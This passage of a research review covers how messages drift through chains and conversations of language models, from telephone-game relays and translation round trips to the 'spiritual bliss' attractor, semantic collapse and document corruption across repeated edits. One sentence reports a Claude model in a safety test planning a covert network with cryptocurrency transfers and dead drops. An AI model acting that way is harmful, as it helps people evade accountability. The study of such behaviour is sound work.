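The gap in survival between persuasive and weak arguments nearly disappeared when each argument was passed on alone. The persuasive arguments are therefore unlikely to have survived just because their key terms were more durable. Instead, the model seems to rank arguments when it has to choose among them. Order may explain part of the gap, because the persuasive argument came first on each side. Readers noticed the loss in the text about the speaker, rating its fairness to both sides 6.5 out of 7 before transmission and 4.5 after. They also gave more weight to safety, one of the arguments against the invitation, but their support for inviting the speaker did not change significantly.

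Two topics are too few to show that chains have no political slant, and a slant can be missed if only the number of arguments is measured. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), comments about a recall campaign in Taiwan influenced some models' judgements much more than others', although the agents almost never repeated what the comments said.

The last of the five studies tracked emotion in five versions of a post about changing jobs, which expressed anxiety, anger, joy, hope or disgust. At every tenth step, a judge model chose which of these five labels best fit the text. After 100 steps, it still gave the original label to 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones. Only 32% of the hopeful posts kept their label, and most of the rest had become joyful. Of the disgusted posts, 4% still read as disgusted and 61% read as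 hopeful. The judge had no neutral option, so even a post that had lost all emotion received one of the five labels. The result for disgust doesn't fit Ghafouri and Ferrara's proposal that basic emotions survive and complex ones don't, because psychologists usually list disgust as a basic emotion.

They also varied the strength of feeling in a happier version of the post. All the posts became calmer, but they did not settle at one level. The post that started as the second most excited ended up calmer than the one that started as the second calmest, so a post's wording must matter as well as its intensity.

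The largest change came after the chain ended, when the model rewrote the final text for a human reader. The share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and more than half became hopeful. A change of audience can evidently alter a message's tone more than 100 rounds of relaying between machines do. In the library study, by contrast, rewriting for people had almost no effect on the number of surviving details.

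The Gemini results neither replicate nor refute the ChatGPT experiments, because the models, instructions and measures all differed. Gemini made negative posts milder and left positive ones almost as positive as before, which seems at odds with ChatGPT's bias toward bad news. But the ChatGPT experiments counted events, while the Gemini experiment rated tone, and a model could describe the broken seatbelt cheerfully and still keep it in the story.

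### Facts that change in translation

Information can be lost in ways other than omission. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a model translate an English text into another language and back, up to 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the meaning. They used 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

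One news item, translated by Llama through Thai, changed as follows.

| Round | Who | What happened | The 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver | His load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car | The car's value, in pounds |
| 2 | A lorry driver | One stone slab fell off and damaged a passing car | The most the car could be worth, in pounds |
| 10 | A bus | A large rock came off it, and passing cars swerved off the road | A fine, in dollars |
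| 50 | A bus | A large rock struck it as it changed lanes, causing an explosion | Compensation, in dollars |
| 100 | A small car | A large rock collided with it, causing an explosion | Compensation, in dollars |

By the 50th round, the vehicle that caused the accident had become its victim. The number survived all 100 rounds, so a count like the one in the library study could score it as intact, although it no longer referred to the same thing. Disputed claims pose a similar problem, because a text may repeat a claim to deny it. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) therefore argues for measuring separately whether a text contains a claim, rejects it or endorses it.

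To measure accuracy, Mohamed and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each new version into single claims and check them against the original. This detects invention and distortion, whereas the library study detected omission. Accuracy fell least through French, German and Dutch and most through Thai. In the news articles, it fell on average about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French for Llama, and more than five times as fast for Mistral. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. But Thai also differs more from English in script and grammar, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

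Chains with several languages did even worse. When Llama and Mistral took turns at random and each round passed through both French and Thai, only 6% of the claims in the text matched the original after ten rounds. With Chinese and German added, 5% matched. Both kinds of chain ended at 4%. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that complex chains distort information faster. But each round requires three translations with two intermediate languages and five with four intermediate languages, so ten rounds meant 30 translations for the first kind of chain and 50 for the second. The extra translations alone could explain such a small difference.

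Temperature and instructions had clearer effects, though the tests used only 30 news articles and the Llama model. In translation through French at a temperature close to 0, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1 it kept falling. One article reported that European football's governing body had fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed the national anthems. After 100 rounds at the lowest temperature, the text still reported this correctly. At 0.75, it said the anthems had been "deemed offensive", and at 1 it mentioned only "incidents".

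In the comparison of prompts, the simplest asked only for a translation, the standard one also asked the model to preserve the meaning, and the strictest forbade it to add, omit or change any detail. Accuracy was higher with stricter prompts.

Accuracy also fell when the models rephrased text within English, and it was still falling after 100 rounds. All these models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so their rates of loss are weak evidence of how quickly the far larger models of late 2026 would lose accuracy. The experiment shows that an instruction to preserve everything is not enough by itself to prevent loss.

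### How much the instruction determines the result

A prompt can affect results enough to change a study's conclusion. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations in which groups of language models stand in for human society. One of the six requirements abbreviated in its title is minimal control, which means that the instructions must not push the agents towards the result under study. Six current models reviewed the prompts and judged that about half contained such steering.

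One of the studies that the auditors reran was a rumour chain from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, which compared language models with people on seven well-known psychological effects. In the chain, 15 agents passed on a short message, and it remained largely accurate. The prompt had told each agent to convey the message "as accurately as possible". The auditors repeated the experiment with three groups of chains:

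- one kept the original instruction;
- one asked the agents only to relay the message;
- one told them to be as inaccurate as possible.

Each group had 100 chains, five from each of 20 starting texts. The model was an early-2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, already old by the time of the audit. Software compared the meaning of each message with that of the original.

Messages drifted from the original significantly faster without the request for accuracy. If the published coefficient is the extra loss of similarity per step, as the wording suggests, it adds up to about 0.16 over 15 steps, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. The auditors also found no significant difference between the neutral chains and those told to be inaccurate, and they conclude that the high fidelity resulted from the prompt. The first comparison supports that conclusion. The second is much weaker evidence because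 its standard error was nearly ten times as large, so it could have missed a considerable difference. A similarity score also can't show which facts changed, or whether the neutral chains dropped details or invented them.

The audit covers claims that models behave like people, and it explicitly exempts research on how groups of machines behave. A request for accuracy spoils an experiment meant to test whether models behave like people. In research on groups of machines, the request is part of the system, and an engineer who wants a faithful relay can include it. Liu and colleagues' result therefore fairly describes what the agents did under that instruction, though it doesn't show what they would do without it.

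The objection applies equally to experiments that found heavy losses. "Share the important parts" and "make it shorter" both encourage the model to leave things out, so the nine details that survived in the library article don't show a natural rate of loss, just as the accurate rumour didn't show a natural rate of fidelity. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), which scores relays on exact facts, also notes that most earlier chains used translation or social content.

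This criticism applies less to the order in which details disappear than to how many disappear. ChatGPT's instruction to shorten the stories did not favour bad events over good ones, and Gemini's instruction did not favour a city's name over a councilman's objection, except through how each model judged importance. The comparison with people remains doubtful, because ChatGPT left out details to shorten the stories, not because it forgot them. The stories and the human results may also have been in its training data, since they came from published papers. A better test would give newly written stories to a current model under three separate instructions, to be accurate, to be brief, and simply to pass the message on. A preference that appeared under all three would be much easier to attribute to the model.

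## Conversations between models that end in the same place

In all of these chains, each agent received only the latest text. In a conversation, the history stays in the input, and after a few turns the models have written most of it. Models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so if the first replies are warm, the next one is most likely to be warm too.

This kind of imitation does not by itself favour any topic. Suppose two models have written ten turns, six about consciousness and four about music. If they choose each new topic in proportion to its share of the earlier turns, the next turn has a 60% chance of being about consciousness. Across many such conversations, the average share stays at 60%, as in neutral drift, but individual conversations end with different mixtures, depending on chance in their first few turns. If the models instead write about the more common topic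 69% of the time when its share is 60%, that share tends to grow until the other topic disappears. Even then, a conversation that happened to begin with more music would probably end with music. If hundreds of conversations end on the same topic, something they share, such as the model or its prompt, must favour that topic from the outset.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

In May 2025, Anthropic described the best-known case of such convergence in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the model. The researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the two soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity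 or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or blank messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

Anthropic also counted words and emojis in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "dance" and "eternal" each appeared in at least 99% of them. The emoji averages are less informative. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals, and about five-sixths of the conversations contained none.

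Later accounts often overstate how common the final, spiritual stage was. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum comment, puts it at about 100% of open-ended conversations, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) puts it at more than 90%. Anthropic's figure of 90–100% refers to conversations that turned to consciousness, an earlier and milder stage. Anthropic wrote only that "most" reached the spiritual stage. The folded-hands emoji, typical of the closing messages in the published excerpts, appeared in 42.5% of conversations.

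These conversations are weak evidence of an attractor because they all began with much the same invitation. Anthropic's safety tests provide better evidence. The model in those tests had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of conversations still reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one of them, the model began by planning a covert network with cryptocurrency transfers and dead drops, and ended by writing about a "gateless gate" and naming the Buddha. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), which covers the slightly later Claude Opus 4.1, reports that spiritual declarations were rare in another large set of simulated tests, with no clear difference between the two models, so the rate evidently depends on the scenarios or the scoring.

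The final stage also depended on the models being required to continue. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emojis and the silence. Part of the bliss state may therefore come from the requirement that both models keep writing, since a model that has already said goodbye can do little in its next message except say goodbye again, perhaps more briefly.

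### Which models reach it

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of Claude for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. For each model, it ran 200 conversations of 30 turns, using varied wordings of the prompt "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the exchange was a performance (46% of conversations), Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%), and Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience (50%).

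The endings also changed. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those between models of the 4.5 generation or later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% of its conversations by exchanging single emojis, and Opus 4.6 ended 57% that way. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances remained coherent but kept returning to their inability to stop. In one of these, an instance promised to let the other have the last word, the other thanked it for the gift, and they kept exchanging messages.

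Anthropic does not explain why the bliss state disappeared, but the procedure was the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models. Conversations lost direction in every generation. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but they drifted away from it within a few turns and then either tried to finish or began repeating themselves.

A study from November 2026 partly conflicts with this history. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran conversations of 60 messages between two instances of the same model, each opening with "Hello!". They report that four of seven models settled into the bliss state within the first half of the conversation:

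- Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic;
- Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from Google;
- DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek;
- Qwen3 235B, from Alibaba.

Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in earlier phases. The state therefore appears in models from more than one developer, but is not common to all models.

The conflict concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to the generation in which Anthropic no longer found the state. Different definitions may explain it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself as a judge to assign each stretch of 14 messages to one of six phases, and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. A conversation that had dwindled to emojis could count as symbolic compression, and therefore as bliss, whereas Anthropic counted such endings separately. The prompt may also have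 contributed. In it, Lopez-Sola and colleagues invited the models to explore any direction "that calls to you" and to "engage authentically", and they modelled it partly on an earlier project to map the bliss state.

They suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than from a particular model or prompt, because models reached it from different starting points. Their main experiment does not support this well, because all its conversations had the same prompt and opening word, and three of the seven models mostly went elsewhere. However, at least one model outside the four listed above also reached the bliss state. In the part of the study that compared 30 conversations by six models, 21 reached it. The four models produced only 20 of the 30, so at least one of the 21 came from Grok 4.3 or GPT-4.1 nano.

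Lopez-Sola and colleagues also placed finished conversations before new questions to test whether they changed the models' answers. After a conversation, models agreed less often that the world works like a mechanism and more often that nature is conscious. They also gave safe answers more often when asked for dangerous scientific information, especially Gemini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. This increase was larger after conversations that had reached bliss, but those conversations and the others came mostly from different models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, so the spiritual content may explain little of the increase. A conversation can still change how a frozen model behaves on an unrelated task while the conversation remains in its input.

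### What could drive the escalation

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described the bliss state as the result of "some sort of feedback loop". Most explanations include such a loop but differ over what it amplifies.

One possible explanation for why these conversations end in the same place is that a slight bias builds up over many turns. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* begins with a game of telephone played with AI-generated pictures, which usually ends with grotesque caricatures of black people. On this view, a bias that is hard to see in one copy becomes obvious after many. In conversation, as Ko and Geiping summarise the idea, each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone, and the increases add up.

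For a conversation to exaggerate a model's usual tone, each reply has to be stronger than the message it answers. Suppose a model's usual warmth is 6 on a scale of 10. If each reply moves a tenth of the way from the previous message's warmth towards 6, the conversation settles at 6. It gets warmer than that only if a message at 6 gets a reply at, say, 6.2. The bliss state looks like exaggeration, because the opening messages in Anthropic's excerpts are only friendly and curious. A fair test would compare the conversations with an equally long text that a single instance wrote by itself.

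The second explanation concerns the character that developers train a model to play. Ko and Geiping review an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that the "assistant" is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training. An assistant is defined mostly by its relation to a person who needs help, so without that person the model may fall back on whatever its training reinforced most. They also discuss work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the assistant character. Models move away from that character in long conversations, particularly when they discuss their own nature.

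The third explanation is that models imitate the context. A conversation can get stuck in mutual gratitude even if no reply is stronger than the one before it, but imitation does not explain why the models began thanking each other.

These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results if an experimenter changes one part of the set-up.

| Explanation | Partner whose messages add nothing | Models see only the latest message | Model with different training |
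|---|---|---|---|
| Slight bias reflected back and forth | Escalation slows or stops | Escalation continues | Ends elsewhere if the bias differs |
| Trained character | Escalation continues | Escalation continues | Ends elsewhere |
| Imitation of context | Escalation continues, from the model's own turns | Escalation slows or stops | Depends mainly on the early turns |

Anthropic's comparison of Claude generations tests the last column. The models ended in different places, and each had a characteristic topic across 200 conversations. Imitation alone would not produce these differences, though it may still explain why the models stay where they end up.

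Another experiment in the Mythos Preview card gave the model a nearly empty partner, a user who sent only the word "hi", over and over. For about seven turns, the model remarked on the repetition. It then typically began telling stories, which grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns and often reached a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emojis, or to "hi". Escalation and collapse into emojis therefore do not require a partner that reflects the model's tone. But the conversations became epic adventures rather than spiritual ones, so the experiment does not show whether bliss requires such a partner.

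### Debates between unlike partners

All of these conversations were self-play. Pairing different models shows whether a partner can keep a model from reaching its usual end point. Ko and Geiping tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. One agent supported a proposal and the other opposed it, and each received three reasons for its side. They ran debates between copies of the same model and between different models, using seven models in the main comparison.

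Researchers converted every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for the topic, which leaves mainly differences in style and approach. Self-play debates by different models began in a shared region of this space and moved apart over the 20 turns. Repeated runs of selected models returned to similar regions, even when both agents had the neutral role of "discussant". The regions are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the assigned roles or of a single unusual run. However, subtracting the topic average itself removes much of the difference between topics, so the results don't show that the debates converged on the same subject.

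To quantify how distinct the regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a separation score for each model. They took the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model, and divided this by the spread of its own final messages. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the average squared distance between two sets of points can be written as

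*d*² = *W*ₐ + *W*ᵦ + *D*²,

where *W*ₐ and *W*ᵦ are the spreads of the two sets and *D* is the distance between their centres. The score is *d*²/*W*ₐ, so it can never be below 1. Two models whose messages were scattered in exactly the same way around the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. A low score does not rule out separate regions, because the nearest model's messages may simply be less scattered. The scores just can't establish them, which leaves the repeated runs and the diverging paths as the better evidence.

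For debates between different models, Ko and Geiping drew a line from a model's endpoint in self-play to its partner's, and measured how far along this line the model ended in the debate. A pull of 0 means the model ended level with its own self-play endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it ended level with its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27. GPT-4.1 nano, which Ko and Geiping call especially malleable, had the highest, at 0.67. That figure comes from a single pairing, with another OpenAI model, so it isn't comparable with averages over several partners.

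They also measured how much closer the two final messages were than when each model debated itself.

| Pair | Which model pulled harder, and by how much | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Nemotron | Claude Haiku, by 0.54 | 4% |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku, by 0.51 | 32% |
| Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash | Claude Haiku, by 0.48 | 37% |
| Claude Haiku and Grok 4.1 | Claude Haiku, by 0.26 | 2% |
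| Claude Haiku and Qwen 3.5 | Claude Haiku, by 0.04 | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini, by 0.36 | 68% |

Across all 17 pairings, the distance fell by 24% on average, so different models became somewhat more alike but kept most of their differences. They also moved in directions unrelated to the partner's usual end point, by an average of about 0.8 times the distance between the two end points. This is more than any model's average movement towards its partners.

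Some of the measured pull would appear even if partners had no influence. A self-play end point comes from the last turn of a debate, so it depends partly on chance. If it fell far from the model's usual region, the end of any other debate would probably fall nearer to that region, and so nearer to the partner. The formula would count this as a pull, and a larger one for models whose messages vary more. This seems to have happened with Nemotron. Claude Haiku seems to pull it more strongly than any other model, yet their final messages were hardly closer than in separate debates. The pairings of Claude Haiku with GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash are more convincing because the distance between final messages also fell by about a third. Even there, two messages from one debate may be similar because they discuss the same point.

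Ko and Geiping avoided some of these problems by having a judge model score every turn for traits such as flattery, agreement and rebuttal. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself the most, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the next model scored 0.12. Anthropic found the same habit in Haiku's free conversations, so it appears both in policy debates and when there is no task. Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they did when talking to copies of themselves. Similarly, models that flattered their partners a lot tended to make those partners more flattering.

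Opinions changed differently from style, and a model can pick up its partner's manner without adopting its view. After each turn, the agents answered a questionnaire on their position. In neutral self-play, each model settled at its own level of support, with Grok 4.1 more favourable and Claude Haiku less so, but positions did not become steadily more extreme, unlike in some simulated echo chambers. In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents usually moved towards neutrality, while Grok kept a strong position.

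### A thousand rounds without a topic

Debates of 20 turns may be too short to show where a conversation settles. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three instances of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or assigned task. Each instance could see recent messages and retrieve older ones from a memory store. They ran the experiment three times on each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, both far more capable than the models in the telephone-game chains.

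The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving away from the start. Kong and colleagues measured this as the distance between embeddings of ten-round stretches, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Stretches from the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten rounds. The researchers call this combination of a growing vocabulary and limited meaning "semantic collapse".

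A conversation that stays a constant distance from its start may not be narrowing, because it could keep moving to new subjects that are all equally far from where it began. The Vendi score measures narrowing more directly by estimating how many different meanings a stretch of text contains relative to its number of passages. It fell between the early and late parts of the conversations, but only by 0.02 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038).

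The difference from human conversation was much larger. Kong and colleagues took six open discussions from Reddit and had models discuss the same topics at the same length. The human discussions had a Vendi score 0.31 higher and moved 0.14 further from their opening. The two Vendi comparisons divide the text differently, so their sizes are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that conversations between models have little variety from early on and lose only slightly more after that. Six threads are a small sample, and Reddit contributors bring in news and personal experience that a closed group of models cannot get.

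#### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds. They changed the temperature, message length, memory and prompt, and one version of the prompt asked for variety. They gave agents detailed identities based on the biographies of scholars such as Herbert Simon and Judea Pearl. They mixed models from different companies, changed the number of agents, switched software frameworks and inserted random disturbances every 30 rounds. None of this reliably increased the range of meaning within a conversation.

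Temperature had the most striking effect. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 36-fold but reduced the average distance between its text and the opening from 0.15 to 0.02. This is probably because at high temperature the text is close to random from the first round, and random strings of words have similar embeddings.

Training a small Qwen model to produce more varied output made separate conversations differ more from one another, which was the only significant improvement on either measure. In the transcripts, however, each conversation had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense, so a measure of variety can improve even as the conversations get worse.

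The failures are less conclusive than their number suggests. Each condition had only three conversations per model, and the correction for multiple comparisons made significance harder to reach, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Some prompts increased variety in individual models, but not consistently across models. The tests do rule out a large, general improvement from the versions of the interventions that Kong and colleagues tried.

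Two of the interventions are relevant to the explanations for the bliss state. One altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B to make it less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with and flatter the other speaker. This reduced its bias towards compliance by 58%, but its conversations still levelled off. The other used two models that hobbyists had retrained to refuse fewer requests, and their conversations levelled off too. Levelling off therefore probably doesn't require excessive agreeableness or safety training, though both could still influence where a conversation settles.

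#### Evidence of copying inside the model

Kong and colleagues favour imitation of context as the mechanism. To look for it, they fed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Some are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the probability of whatever followed them. If "perfect" has often come before "stillness" in a transcript, an induction head makes "stillness" more likely the next time "perfect" appears.

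In 759 cases of such copying, the model scored the earlier continuation 3.9 higher than comparable alternatives on its internal scale, which typically makes it about 50 times as likely. The earlier continuation ranked first in 61% of cases. The copying also became somewhat stronger as the conversations went on (p = 0.04).

This shows that the mechanism for imitation was active, at least in one small model from 2024, but not that it caused the levelling off. Induction heads will be more active whenever a conversation becomes repetitive, whatever the reason, because there is more to copy. A stronger test would be to disable those heads and see whether the conversation still settles. Kong and colleagues also point out that rare words from the opening rounds disappeared while common ones survived. Random loss would produce that pattern without any preference, as with the fiction that Riis's trigram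 models rewrote.

One result counts against imitation as the whole explanation. When Kong and colleagues removed the memory from GPT-4-mini agents, the agents' vocabulary grew faster, but both measures of semantic variety fell. If copying from old messages were the main constraint, removing those messages should have broadened the conversation. Perhaps the agents kept returning to the ideas they were disposed to produce because they had no record of having already used them. In that case, the repetition would come from the agents' own disposition, and the message history would partly limit it.

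#### One agent is enough, and the end points differ

When a single model continued from its own output, its distance from the opening rose and then levelled off, much as it did in groups of three or five. Kong and colleagues conclude that exchange between agents may not be necessary for this. Companies therefore can't avoid the problem by replacing a group with one long-running agent, and researchers can't attribute it to social influence without testing a single agent under the same conditions. Repetition was easy to see in a lone model because its vocabulary stayed small, whereas a group's growing vocabulary could hide it.

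The models also did not all end in the same place. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on separate 200-round conversations to identify which of the five models had written a message. Over the 1,000-round conversations, it gave the correct model an average probability of 99% for Claude Sonnet 5, 97% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 72% for GPT-4-mini, compared with 20% for random guessing. If every conversation had led to the same attractor, the models would have become harder to tell apart.

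In another comparison, all four models came to ask more questions and make fewer statements. However, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualist language. GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached in tone, and the other three became warmer.

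## Chains that keep information intact, and chains that do not

In most of the chains described so far, the models had some freedom to change what they received. Many agents in working systems only have to pass on names, numbers and deadlines so that the next agent can act on them. Drift matters much less for these agents if they rarely lose or change those details.

### Copying a list of facts

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Sicheng Zeng tested whether chains keep information intact, using short work briefs about software migrations, technical incidents and logistics. A program wrote each brief around twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, how many days remained and what was forbidden. Each agent in a six-step chain had to rewrite the complete brief, at a temperature of 0.7. A grading model then answered twelve questions using only the rewritten brief, and software compared its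 answers with the original facts. Because the facts were invented, the grading model could not guess them from general knowledge.

Zeng tested five message formats with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and in each one at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six steps. Most of the loss happened at the first step, when the model converted the brief into the required format. In one format, the model wrote prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and 100 chains lost no facts over six steps. Without that instruction, prose chains lost 0.4 percentage points between the first step and the last. At that rate, they would lose about four points over 50 steps, but six steps are too few to show whether the rate would hold.

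Real agents usually do some work on a message before passing it on. Zeng therefore ran another set of chains in which each agent first had to explain which part of the brief was most urgent. Software removed the explanation before the next step. The share of facts that survived changed by less than half a percentage point in every format.

A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with 61% to 82% of the facts under the same instructions. It again did best with prose and the instruction to copy exactly, keeping 96% after one step and 82% after six. It lost about 3% of the remaining facts per step, so an agent that loses little in one handover can still lose almost a fifth of a brief in six. The two models differ in developer, age and size, and Zeng ran the smaller one in a compressed form, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

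The DeepSeek result differs sharply from the result for the library article, where Gemini lost half of the claims in a single step. The most likely reason is that Gemini's task was to share the important parts, while DeepSeek's was to reissue everything.

### A planted error

Zeng also tested what happens to a false fact, using only the weak model. After the third step, a program replaced the owner's name with a plausible one that appeared nowhere else in the brief, for example "Felix Okafor" with "Hassan Petrov". Zeng then continued two versions of each chain for three more steps, one with the true name and one with the false name. This was possible in only 164 of 200 chains because the true name had already disappeared from the others.

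The false name reached the last step in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, and the true name in 86–100%. The model evidently copied whichever name it received. The false name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts, although for unrestricted prose the margin of error does not rule out a loss of up to 13 points.

A faithful relay therefore preserves mistakes as well as facts. But nothing else in the brief implied the correct name, so no agent could have known the name it received was wrong. The experiment doesn't show that models pass on errors they could detect.

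It also could not have revealed a pull toward an attractor, because an agent's prior did not favor either name. In the bakery example, agents altered faithful reports because the reports seemed improbable. An experimenter could test for this by planting an unlikely but true value, such as a deadline of 700 days for a routine repair, and checking whether chains change it to an ordinary value more often than they change an ordinary value to an unlikely one.

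### Edits that should cancel out

Work documents are usually longer than these briefs, and agents have to do more than copy them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what happens to such documents over many edits. It uses pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges those files in a fresh session into one list in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write a correct answer for comparison.

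Each edit is one step in a transmission chain, because the model receives the current files and one instruction but no earlier version. Laban and colleagues collected 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, subtitles and recipes. They wrote a scoring program for each field that ignores harmless changes. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. A model that ignored both instructions would also return a perfect document, because it would have changed nothing, so they checked that the models attempted the edits.

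The table gives the average scores of six of the 19 models, where 100 means that the document came back intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. As in the telephone-game chains, results from short tests did not reliably predict results from longer ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

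Laban and colleagues extended the chains to 100 edits for four OpenAI models by repeating the same pairs of instructions. GPT-5.4's score fell from 73 after 20 edits to 59 after 100, and GPT-4.1's fell from 49 to 33. None of the four levelled off, but the losses slowed considerably. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing the same proportion every 20 edits as it did in the first 20, it would have ended at about 21. The slowdown may occur because the average combines robust documents with fragile ones, which lose most of their content early. The damaged versions may also be easier to carry through the same edits again.

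The averages also make the decline look smoother than it was. At least 80% of each model's total loss came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points, while many other round trips did almost no damage. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its 20-edit chains. This differs from a slight bias that acts at every step, and a constant rate of loss per step would describe few individual documents well. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which readers are less likely to notice than deletions.

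These results look much worse than Zeng's, but length explains a good part of the difference. Zeng's messages averaged fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), while documents in the main editing experiment had several thousand. When Laban and colleagues varied the length, GPT-5.4 scored 96 after six edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens. That is close to Zeng's figures, although the two scores measure different things. After 20 edits, it scored 91 on those documents and 60 on documents of 10,000 tokens.

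Edits that reorganised a whole document, by splitting, merging or classifying its contents, did more damage than local changes. In Python programs, 17 of the 19 models preserved almost everything over 20 edits. Irrelevant files in the input increased the damage, lowering GPT-5.4's score from 78 to 72. Basic tools for editing files and running code did not help, though better-designed tools might.

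The exact scores will soon be out of date. The final score rose from 15 to 72 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which are 16 months apart. There seems to be no published rerun on the stronger models that appeared later in 2026, so their rate of loss is unknown. The method should stay useful for longer than the scores. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) says the work aims to develop ways to evaluate long delegated tasks.

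### A question that later agents never see

The steepest reported fall in accuracy is in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), which used 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly by itself. Chains of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, and guessing would score 25%.

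In the chain of three, the first agent read the question and wrote two or three paragraphs analyzing it and identifying the relevant fields of knowledge, but was instructed not to answer it. The second agent received only this analysis and reasoned about the options. The third received only that reasoning and picked a letter. The agents were not repeating an answer, so the figures above do not show an answer degrading through repetition.

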